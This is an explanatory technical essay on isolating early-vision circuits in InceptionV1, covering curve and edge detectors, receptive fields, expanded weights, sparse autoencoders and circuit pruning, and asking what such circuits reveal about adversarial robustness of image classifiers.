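# Isolating early-vision circuits in neural networks, and what they teach about adversarial robustness

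## What is an early-vision circuit, and why study it outside its network?

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises images by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new grids of numbers from the previous layer's grids, using weights learned in training. The last layer gives a score for each category, such as "terrier" or "school bus". Since no engineer chose the weights, nobody knows in advance what the numbers in the middle layers represent. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by working back from the weights to the algorithm they carry out.

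Early vision is the part of image-classifying neural networks that researchers understand best. It consists of the first few layers, which detect edges, colour contrast, curves and simple shapes. An early-vision circuit is the set of connections that produces one of these detectors, and researchers have identified the particular connections for some of them. Image classifiers also have a well-known weakness. An attacker can often change the category a network assigns to a photograph by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A small circuit, unlike a whole network, is simple enough for people to understand, so studying one might reveal the cause of this weakness and perhaps a cure. This only works if the circuit behaves the same way outside the network, faults included.

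### How a layer computes a neuron

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A layer turns its input channels into a new set of output channels, and people who study circuits call each output channel a neuron. A neuron computes the same function at every position in the image, and the number it produces at a position is its activation there.

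A small grid of weights, the kernel, connects one input channel to one neuron. The computer lays the kernel over a patch of the channel, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the kernel along and repeats. It does this for every input channel, each with its own kernel, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, write the operation as

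$$A_{\text{out}} = \sum_{\text{in}} w_{\text{out},\text{in}} * A_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $A$ is a channel, $w$ a kernel, $b$ the bias and the asterisk stands for convolution, the sliding multiplication just described. A last step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero.

A neuron that applies a 3×3 kernel whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1), followed by a ReLU, detects vertical edges, but only those with the dark side on the left. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a uniform patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. On a patch whose left column is 0.2 and whose right column is 0.8, the sum is 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8. If the two columns are swapped, the sum is −1.8, which the ReLU turns into 0.

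A neuron's value before the ReLU is a sum of contributions from its kernels, so we can divide it exactly among them. We can't do the same across layers, because the ReLU makes an early connection's contribution to a later neuron depend on which neurons in between are above zero.

### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Most of what researchers know about early vision in neural networks comes from one image classifier. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, but later work mostly calls it InceptionV1. It set the state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. It takes images of 224×224 pixels and has 22 layers of weights. Interpretability researchers treat each "Inception module", a block of parallel branches with kernels of different sizes, as one layer. They therefore count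 the early part of the network as five layers, which contain seven of the 22 layers of weights and have 1,056 neurons in total.

| Layer | Neurons | Kernel sizes | Typical detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | edges at one orientation, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | edges at one orientation, whichever side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | lines, corners, tiny curves, textures |
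| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | spirals, larger circles, object boundaries, fur, eyes |

Each first-layer neuron has a bias and three 7×7 kernels, one per colour, which contain 147 weights in total. Many of these neurons are Gabor filters, in which bands of positive and negative weights lie side by side, similar to the toy kernel above. Gabor filters tend to come in pairs with opposite signs. This makes sense because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so one neuron outputs zero exactly where the other responds. A second-layer neuron can add the two outputs and respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Complex cells in the visual cortex behave similarly.

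From there the detectors become more complex but remain understandable. About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 respond to lines. One neuron in mixed3a responds to small circles, and its strongest inputs come from short-curve detectors and a cruder circle detector in the layer below. Another neuron in mixed3a detects black and white. Its large weights come from colour detectors and are nearly all negative, so any colour suppresses it. Boundary detectors in mixed3b combine several cues. Perhaps the most important comes from high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other, as when a sharp object is in front of a blurred background.

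Many early-vision neurons have a known function, but the names are human categories, and some neurons don't fit them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) examined the same five layers using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activations with a few features from a large dictionary. They decomposed neuron 44 of conv2d1, which earlier researchers could not classify, into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex edge filters. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

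### Features, circuits and faithfulness

This way of reading networks goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which made three claims and called them speculative. The first is that features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations and often just single neurons, are the fundamental units of a network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can be studied rigorously. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. *Zoom In* offered only anecdotal evidence for universality, based on curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors seen in four families of convolutional network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds to that evidence by describing lines combining into curve detectors in three vision transformers, which are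 built quite differently from InceptionV1.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of some features and the weights between them. This is enough to draw a circuit, but to run it by itself one also has to decide what happens to everything left out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) includes that decision in its definition of a circuit, which is the function obtained by keeping the chosen components and fixing the activations of all the others.

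Ablation, or patching, means fixing a component's activation to see what depends on it. The simplest value to use is zero, but a neuron may seldom or never take that value on real images, and the layers above may then respond to the unusual value itself. Alternatives include the component's average over many images and its value on a different image. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) erase the object from a photograph, fill the hole with plausible background, and use the activations from this edited copy.

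An isolated circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full network on the same inputs, but researchers measure this in quite different ways. Żukowska and colleagues require the circuit to perform the task almost as well as the full model. Hamblin and colleagues compute the correlation between a neuron's original activations and the circuit's activations over 2,000 images. Hadad and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires the two outputs to stay within a fixed distance of each other for every input in a continuous region. A circuit that returned half of every original activation would score perfectly on correlation but could fail Hadad and colleagues' test badly.

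### Adversarial examples, attacks and training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated budget, so that a model or a neuron responds wrongly. One common budget caps the change to each pixel value, say at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another caps the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.01 gives a length of about 3.9. Switching 15 values from fully dark to fully bright gives the same length. A length budget that is tight for a whole classifier may therefore be very loose for one early neuron at one position, because an attacker can concentrate the whole change on the small patch that affects that neuron.

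To find such inputs, attackers mostly follow gradients. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard method. With a cap on each pixel, one step of it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model is about the true label $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the allowed range. An attack on a single neuron replaces the loss with the neuron's activation and pushes that activation up or down.

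Adversarial training applies the attack during training. At each step the trainer finds a damaging change $\delta$ within the budget $S$ for each image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 89 per cent accuracy under their strongest attacks on handwritten digits, but only 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also found that a robust network needs considerably more capacity than one that only classifies ordinary images. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it kept reaching similar losses. This is good evidence that gradient methods will find nothing much worse, but it does not guarantee that no isolated worse case exists.

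Adversarial robustness is resistance to such changes, and it is easy to confuse with faithfulness. If a neuron in the full network responds wrongly to an attacked image, a faithful circuit for that neuron must respond wrongly too. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit "input-robust" when it agrees with the network throughout a region of inputs, even if both are wrong there.

### The case for isolation

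InceptionV1 computes each layer only from earlier ones, so a neuron in mixed3a has the same value whether or not the later layers exist. A researcher can delete those layers without any approximation, leaving five of the 22 layers of weights. Cutting connections that do feed the neuron is harder, but researchers can sometimes remove nearly all of them. In AlexNet, an older classifier, Hamblin and colleagues took a third-layer neuron with 12,864 kernels leading into it and found a circuit of 13 kernels that produced activations highly correlated with the original neuron's.

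Early vision is attractive for studying attacks in particular because researchers can specify the correct response. A line at thirty degrees has a formula, unlike "terrier", so a researcher can draw the line, rotate it, thicken it or fade it and know at each point how a line detector should respond. Gorton tested curve detectors this way, with synthetic curves of many orientations and radii.

Small circuits also allow a stronger kind of answer, since statements about a small enough circuit "become questions of mathematical reasoning", as Olah and colleagues remark. For example, the absolute values of the toy edge detector's weights add up to 6, so changing each pixel by at most 0.03 can move its sum by at most 0.18. An attacker can reach that limit by darkening the left column and brightening the right by 0.03, or the reverse, so finding the worst attack requires no search.

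With several layers, the worst case can no longer be calculated in one line, and one cannot try every input because pixel values vary continuously. Verification software can still bound the output over a whole region of inputs. Hadad and colleagues used it on four small image models. When they accepted circuits after checking only sampled inputs, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed close to the network throughout the surrounding region. When they required the verifier to approve each removal of a component, all of the circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. This was much slower, taking about fifty minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10 instead of a quarter of a second. Verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, which is a reason to use them on something small, such as an isolated circuit.

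### The case against

The parts removed to isolate a circuit may matter under attack. Hamblin and colleagues object that describing a circuit by a few striking kernels silently ignores every other connection. Even for their best-understood neurons, Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they do not know. The contributions of such weights may largely cancel on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can choose the pixels so that the contributions all have the same sign. A hundred weights of 0.01 can then have as much effect as a single weight of 1. This suggests that a circuit pruned on natural images could look safer than the neuron it came from, though that is an inference from the arithmetic and not an experimental result.

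Channels can also affect each other without a kernel connecting them. The original InceptionV1 has a normalisation step that rescales each activation according to the activity of neighbouring channels, so removing one channel can alter its neighbours. Gorton found that small errors in this step, in a widely used copy of the network, significantly changed the model's behaviour.

Ablation is hard to interpret because the effect of removing a component reflects both the component and how the rest of the system reacts, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. For example, suddenly silencing a certain brain region stops a songbird's song, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. In transformers, later components partly compensate for the loss of attention heads. We can know that a component matters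 to a result without knowing what it does. These examples do not establish how much compensation takes place within the first layers of a convolutional network.

A model could also fail when each early neuron has barely moved, because a small disturbance can grow as it passes through the layers. If every layer enlarged it by half, the seven weight layers of early vision would multiply it by about 17, and all 22 by about 7,500, though real layers are less regular. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, a research proposal, lists five rival explanations of adversarial examples, including the tilt of the boundary between categories. If that explanation is right, there may be nothing to repair in an early circuit. For at least one kind of attack, the relevant computation is in later layers. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often labels an object by a word written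 on it, and *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that information about the writing emerges abruptly in the second half of CLIP's layers.

### From a circuit to a more robust model

Learning something usable about robustness from an isolated circuit takes six steps: tracing a neuron back to the pixels, extracting the connections that matter, checking that the result still behaves like the original, attacking it, repairing it, and returning the repair to the full model. No published study appears to have taken one early-vision circuit through all six. Existing work covers each step, but on different networks and for different purposes.

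Tracing and extraction are the best-established steps. Hamblin and colleagues automated both in several ImageNet models, including an Inception network. Checking a circuit on natural images is routine, but checks over a whole region of inputs exist only for small models.

Most studies of attacks on neurons have examined them inside the complete network. For example, Li, Wang and Fujiwara (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how far an attack shifts individual neurons and ranked them by vulnerability. This shows which neurons shift, but not whether an extracted circuit would shift in the same way.

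The evidence on repair is indirect. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) reports that placing a model of the first stages of biological vision in front of a network made the network more robust. This protection was built in from the start rather than derived from a faulty circuit.

Researchers have twice succeeded in applying their work on circuits to the full model, but neither case fully addresses early-vision circuits and adversarial robustness. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, describes how researchers worked out a curve-detecting circuit of roughly 50,000 parameters in InceptionV1. They wrote its weights by hand, put the copy back into the network and mostly recovered the original performance. They did this to test their understanding of the circuit and did not study robustness. Żukowska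 and colleagues found circuits in CLIP that carry the effect of written words, and suppressed them in the running model as a defence. But those circuits run through the whole transformer, and the attack, a word written across a picture, is visible to anyone.

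## How can a neuron be traced back to the pixels it reads?

Tracing a neuron back to the image means finding out which pixels can affect it and how. The kernel sizes determine which pixels can affect it. Each pixel's effect is easy to see in the first layer, where the kernels are applied directly to the image, but each further layer adds more weights and another ReLU between the pixels and the neuron. Researchers have got furthest with the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which Gorton considers probably the best-characterised neurons in that network.

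### Which pixels can matter

A neuron's receptive field is the patch of pixels that can affect it at one position. In the first layer the patch is as wide as the kernel. Each later layer widens it by the rule

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (k-1)\times s$$

where $r$ is the width of the patch in pixels, $k$ is the width of the kernel and $s$ is the stride so far, meaning the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. A kernel of width three covers three neighbouring positions. The outer two lie $s$ pixels to either side of the middle one, so the patch grows by $2s$.

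The stride increases because some layers skip positions. InceptionV1's first layer moves its 7×7 kernels two pixels at a time, so its outputs are two pixels apart. The max-pooling layer that follows keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 window of a channel. It also moves two positions at a time, so it widens the patch from 7 to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels and doubles the stride to 4. A second max-pool, just before mixed3a, brings the stride to 8. At that stride, a single 5×5 kernel adds 4 × 8 = 32 pixels to the patch's width.

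| Step | Kernel or window | Stride so far | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 1 | 7 |
| max-pool | 3×3 | 2 | 11 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 4 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 4 | 19 |
| max-pool | 3×3 | 4 | 27 |
| mixed3a, 5×5 branch | 5×5 | 8 | 59 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 5×5 | 8 | 91 |

An activation in the last row depends only on a patch of 91×91 pixels in three colours, which is 24,843 values or about a sixth of the image. Neurons in the other branches of mixed3b have patches 59 or 75 pixels wide. The network's normalisation step doesn't change these sizes, because it mixes channels only at the same position.

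Pixels outside the patch can't affect the neuron, and those near its middle usually affect it more than those near its edge. For example, two 5×5 kernels applied in sequence cover a 9×9 grid of positions. The centre of that grid is connected to the output by 25 paths, and each corner by only one.

### Reading a kernel

We can view a first-layer neuron's three kernels as a small colour picture. We can't do this for later kernels, because their inputs are other neurons. A weight of 0.4 from neuron 89 of conv2d2 means little unless we know what neuron 89 detects. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the reader has to name each stored value before the instructions make sense. Instead of names, they use feature visualisations, which are images made by repeatedly adjusting pixels to raise one neuron's activation.

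Once the inputs have labels, a kernel shows where in the patch each input raises or lowers the neuron's activation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons that respond to fine texture beside a smooth area. For one of these, neuron 110 of mixed3a, most of the kernels from conv2d2 fall roughly into two groups, one positive on the left and negative on the right, and the other the reverse. Voss and colleagues factorised the weights of six such detectors, which means they approximated a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. Two patterns accounted for much of what the detectors compute, one combining inputs that respond to fine texture and the other combining inputs that respond to smooth areas. The detectors differ mainly in where they place each pattern.

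Nobody can study every kernel in this way, so researchers usually look at the largest weights and skip the many small ones. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights contribute. The automatic pruning of Hamblin and colleagues also has to discard part of the network.

### Multiplying weights through several layers

To relate a neuron to something further back than the previous layer, one can multiply the weights along the way. If the layers did nothing except convolve, two of them in a row would be equivalent to a single layer with the kernels

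$$e_{\text{out},\text{in}} = \sum_{\text{mid}} w_{\text{out},\text{mid}} * w_{\text{mid},\text{in}}$$

where "mid" runs over the neurons in between. Voss and colleagues call the result expanded weights. In practice they don't multiply anything by hand. They replace each non-linear step in the network with the nearest linear one, or ignore it, and ask the software for the gradient of the late neuron with respect to the early one. In a linear network that gradient is exactly the product of the weights.

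One common use of expanded weights is to skip over a bottleneck, a 1×1 layer that reduces many channels to a few to save computation. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, a bottleneck reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32. A curve detector in that branch has 32 kernels, one for each input, but each input mixes many neurons and often has no clear meaning. Expanding the weights gives 256 kernels, one for each neuron in mixed3a, which are easier to understand even though there are more of them.

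Expanded weights can also reveal a pattern that no single layer shows. Neuron 208 of mixed3b responds to black and white at the centre of its patch. Its strongest inputs are five neurons in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour, but this doesn't explain how they do it. When Voss and colleagues expanded the weights one layer further, to conv2d2, they found that the five inputs together test for the absence of colour at the centre.

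### What ReLU and max-pooling break

The real network is not linear, and sometimes the product of the weights is badly wrong. Take the toy edge detector from the previous section, whose 3×3 kernel $K$ has rows of (−1, 0, 1), and pair it with a second neuron whose kernel is $-K$. A neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs after their ReLUs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(K * x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-K * x) = |K * x|$$

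The neuron responds with 1.8 to an edge between pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8, whichever side is dark. But its expanded weights are $K + (-K)$, which is zero everywhere, so someone who looked only at those weights would wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't respond to the image.

The same thing happens in InceptionV1. Boundary detectors such as neuron 345 of mixed3b take positive input from high-low frequency detectors facing in both directions, because the textured side of an object's edge may be on the left or the right. Fine texture on a given side therefore raises the boundary detector's activation through some inputs and lowers it through others. Voss and colleagues show that neuron 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences the detectors that feed neuron 345, but that this influence nearly disappears from the expanded weights between neurons 89 and 345.

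Max-pooling causes a different problem. It passes on only the largest value in a window, and the position of that value depends on the image. Suppose the two largest of the nine values in a window are 5.0 and 4.9. The output is 5.0. Raising the 4.9 by less than 0.1 has no effect, but raising it by 0.2 makes it the output. No fixed set of weights can describe this behavior. Replacing the maximum with an average gives each value a weight of one ninth, which is a reasonable summary over many images but wrong for nearly every individual image. Two max-pools lie between the pixels and mixed3a, so any expanded weight that reaches back to the image includes this error twice.

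### The gradient at one image

The remedy is to give up on a description that covers every image and ask what the neuron does near a particular one. For a given image, each ReLU is either on or off and each max-pool has one winner. If these stay as they are, then apart from the normalisation step the rest of the computation is linear, and its expanded weights are exact. They are the ordinary gradient of the neuron's activation $a$ with respect to the pixels $x$, and they predict the effect of a change $\delta$:

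$$a(x+\delta) = a(x) + \nabla a(x)\cdot\delta$$

The prediction holds until the change is large enough to switch a ReLU or give a max-pool a new winner.

In the toy example, the gradient is $K$ at a patch with its dark side on the left and $-K$ at the mirror image. Both are correct, but their average is zero, the same uninformative result that the expanded weights give. On the first patch, darkening the left column and brightening the right column by 0.03 adds 0.18 to the response, as the gradient predicts.

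A gradient can also mislead, because it can be zero even when a neuron is sensitive to a change in its input. On a uniform patch, both ReLUs are off and the usual software returns a gradient of zero, but the same small change raises the response by 0.18. Voss and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid relying on a single image, though they left both for later work. One is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons. The other is to collect gradients over many images and factorise them into a few typical cases.

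The gradient is usually more relevant to robustness than expanded weights are, since an attacker starts with one image and wants to know which small changes to it will matter. Expanded weights are better for working out a neuron's general design.

### Testing what a curve detector responds to

A trace is easier to interpret when there is independent evidence of what the neuron detects. Researchers in OpenAI's Circuits project, which published its articles in 2020 and 2021, collected a good deal of such evidence for ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Each detector responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. Together, the ten cover most orientations.

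The researchers examined neuron 379 most closely. It is active in about 11 per cent of cases. The photographs that activate it most contain curves that match its feature visualisation, while those that activate it weakly contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Straight lines leave its sum before the ReLU near zero, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees produce the most negative sums. Many of the top photographs show clocks. To test whether the neuron was detecting clocks, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in mixed3a by its weight to measure its contribution to the result, and found that the contributions came from the curves.

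One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Nearly all the photographs with high activations showed curves, but such activations are very rare. At low activations, many photographs seemed to have no curve. When the researchers weighted each photograph by how strongly the neuron responded, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. Some of the remaining photographs contained faint curves that the labeller had missed. It seems safe to say that a strong response means a curve. Whether every curve produces a response is much harder to establish from photographs, because most of those labelled as curves produced a weak response or none, partly because of labelling errors.

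Other tests avoided this problem by controlling the stimulus. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector, its activation fell and that of the next detector in the family rose. They also drew artificial curves and varied the radius and orientation. The best of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. Sharp angles activated them less than arcs, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner.

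Some barely perceptible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature moved an activation by several standard deviations, and the researchers saw similar fragility as early as the edge detectors of conv2d1. They varied only these two properties, and an attacker who can alter every pixel separately has far more freedom, so they expected worse cases to exist.

### How lines become curves

The circuit behind a curve detector repeats one construction at growing scales, starting from the edge detectors in the first two layers. In conv2d2, 3×3 kernels combine short edges into lines by placing them in a row, or into tiny curves by turning each edge slightly from the one before. These lines and tiny curves feed larger curve detectors in mixed3a, which join with lines to feed the curve detectors in mixed3b.

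At every stage, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape. An arch detector, for instance, takes positive input from horizontal lines at the top of its patch, rising lines on the left and falling lines on the right. This explains why the detectors tolerate different radii, since a slightly flatter arch still has lines at nearly the right angle in each place.

Negative weights matter as much as positive ones. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) traces the kernels between curve detectors in successive layers. A later detector has positive weights from earlier detectors at the same orientation and negative weights from those at the opposite orientation. The detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, but those in mixed3b don't respond to them. The negative weights probably explain at least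 part of that improvement, although this is an inference from the weights.

Colour information follows a similar route. A horizontal line detector takes positive input from neurons that respond to a change of colour across the line, and negative input from those that respond to a change along it. It does this for all hues, so its output doesn't depend on which colours are involved. The transformer circuit in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also begins with colour-contrast features, which combine into a line detector. In the last step, curve and line features combine into a detector for the upper half of a curve.

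### Rotated copies share rotated weights

Ten curve detectors don't require ten separate explanations. Olah and colleagues found that the members of such a family are approximately rotated copies of one neuron, and that their weights rotate with them. If $W_{a \to b}$ is the set of weights from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$, and $T$ turns each neuron into its rotated counterpart, then

$$W_{a \to b} \approx W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

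Equivariance means that rotating the image has the same effect as exchanging the neurons for one another. For example, the connection from a horizontal-line detector to an arch detector has the same form as the connection from a vertical-line detector to a detector for an arch lying on its side. The second connection uses a rotated kernel as well as a rotated input feature.

Families of neurons that detect the same feature at different orientations differ in how far the feature must rotate before it looks the same again. The angle is 360 degrees for curves, 180 for lines and 90 for hatched textures. Some later neurons add up the outputs of a whole family, so they respond to the feature at any orientation. For example, a circle detector takes input from curve detectors of every orientation, placed around its centre.

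The symmetry is only approximate. A 5×5 grid maps onto itself under a quarter turn but not under a 36-degree turn, the spacing ten evenly placed detectors would need. For their diagrams of curve weights, Olah and colleagues picked four detectors a quarter turn apart because these had clean weights, so other members of the family are probably messier. They also trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 exact rotations. It classified images very badly because they had not tried to tune it, but it learned the same kinds of curve and boundary detectors. This suggests the families are a natural solution to the task rather than an accident of one training run. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same kind of regularity in autoencoders trained on synthetic images, where a single matrix can describe how the activations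 change as the image rotates.

The rotational symmetry between curve detectors could save someone studying attacks a lot of work. If it were exact, any pixel change that fooled one detector would, once rotated, fool the next. Because it isn't exact, the differences between supposed copies would also be worth measuring.

### A curve detector built by hand

If curves form from lines in this way, a person who knows the scheme should be able to write the weights without training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Curve Circuits* with the hand-written circuit mentioned earlier. One of them set its weights without looking at InceptionV1's. The circuit follows the sequence above, from Gabor filters to rough lines, then to better lines and early curves, and finally to curves. Each family is a single template in several rotations, with positive weights along the tangent, so setting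 the weights took far fewer decisions than there were weights.

Cammarata and colleagues tested the hand-built and learned curve detectors on drawn curves and found that the hand-built neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-built neurons were less robust to varied colours and textures, which the learned detectors largely ignore. In *200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda reports that the copy mostly recovered InceptionV1's performance, but he gives no figure.

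The experiment is strong evidence that the scheme is enough to detect simple curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 does nothing else. The trouble with colour and texture suggests that the learned circuit contains parts that the scheme omits, perhaps among the many small weights. Two circuits with the same tuning on drawn curves could react quite differently to an arbitrary pattern of small pixel changes. Comparing their gradients on photographs would be one way to test this.

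The most direct follow-up on Nanda's list is to hand-code curve detectors that include colour and measure how much of the original performance they recover. Another is to test whether the approach works for other circuits, preferably beginning with other neurons in early vision. A third is to test the claimed algorithm by causal scrubbing, a method from the research organisation Redwood Research that replaces activations inside the network with activations from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if an arch detector only needs a horizontal line at the top of its patch, the line detector's activation there could come from any photograph with such a line in the same place, and the output should hardly change. Nanda expects that extending the method to images would take significant conceptual work, because precisely controlled images are much harder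 to construct than precisely controlled text.

No published study appears to have answered any of these questions. The closest thing to a follow-up is the patent *Curvature selective convolution filters for visual processing*, which describes configuring a network in advance with a layer of orientation-selective neurons, followed by layers selective for curve segments and for nearly straight contours. This is close to the hand-built design, but the patent describes how to construct networks and doesn't test how InceptionV1 works.

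### When the starting point is not a neuron

All of this assumes that a neuron is the right place to start. None of the ten curve detectors responds strongly to curves at certain orientations, though the network presumably uses those curves too. Superposition could explain these gaps if the missing features are directions spread over several neurons.

Gorton looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders, which approximate the vector of activations $x$ at one position as

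$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on any given input. For mixed3b, Gorton trained one with eight times as many features as neurons on the 5×5 branch, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Some of the resulting features closely match the known curve detectors. Others respond to drawn curves at orientations that fall in the gaps.

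The method also split neurons that had seemed to do two things. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to object boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Neuron 359 responds to curves at two very different orientations. It split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. This supported the suspicion, since the double feature grew weaker and the two single ones stronger. Gorton presents these results as examples from a very early study, not a systematic test, so they show that such features exist but not how common they are.

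Tracing works for a direction much as it does for a neuron. The autoencoder computes each feature from a weighted sum of neurons, so the feature's expanded weights are the same weighted sum of the neurons' expanded weights, and its gradient at an image can be computed in the usual way. But there are more paths to follow, because a feature can spread across several branches of a layer. Gorton at first assumed that each feature would stay within one branch, and later trained autoencoders on all the branches of mixed3b together. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, and many others were spread widely. A trace that follows one branch would therefore miss part of nearly every feature. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports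 examples of superposition across layers, so a trace may need to start from more than one layer.

More recent work suggests that separate directions may not be the right unit for curves. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose features are blocks of several directions each. One block responded to curves at every orientation, and the orientation determined where in the block the activation lay. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the activation moved around a closed loop. On this view, the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features each cover part of that loop, and the gaps between neurons are the parts that no neuron covers.

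Fel and colleagues allowed the block 16 dimensions. To measure how these were used, they decomposed the loop into Fourier modes, which are components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on during a full turn. The first three carried 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance, 89 per cent in total. The mode that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees, which may be why some families of neurons repeat after 180 degrees. Any loop can be described with enough Fourier modes, so the decomposition is informative only because so few account for most of the variance. Fel and colleagues report that this concentration is far from what a random baseline gives.

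If they are right, a complete trace for curves would start from a small subspace, with perhaps six dimensions if each of the three main modes takes two, and would yield several sets of pixel weights instead of one. That is still manageable, but the trace could miss part of a small adversarial change. The network computes a neuron's activation directly, whereas a feature or a block comes from a second network that reconstructs the activations imperfectly. If the reconstruction leaves out part of the change, a trace that starts from the feature won't show that part.

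## How are the connections that matter selected and the rest removed?

Tracing a neuron back to the pixels usually turns up too many connections to study. The first circuit diagrams showed only a few kernels, which researchers picked by eye, mostly one layer at a time. Hamblin and colleagues automated the selection and extended it back to the pixels. Their method, circuit pruning, scores every kernel by its estimated effect on one chosen neuron, keeps the kernels with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.

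### The pruning problem

Let $f(\theta; x)$ be the chosen neuron's response to an image $x$ in a network with weights $\theta$. Circuit pruning looks for a second set of weights $\bar\theta$ that solves

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i) \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\bar\theta\|_0 \le K, \quad \bar\theta_j \in \{\theta_j, 0\}$$

The sum is the total change in the neuron's responses to $n$ images. The first condition allows at most $K$ nonzero weights. The second requires each weight to keep its original value or become zero, which rules out retraining. Engineers who prune a network to make it faster normally retrain it afterwards to recover accuracy. But a retrained circuit might reproduce the neuron's responses through a new computation, and Hamblin and colleagues wanted to find the computation already in the network.

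Connections are kept or removed as whole kernels rather than single weights. Each kernel is one arrow in a circuit diagram, so removing kernels simplifies the diagram. Removing scattered weights would leave nearly every arrow in place.

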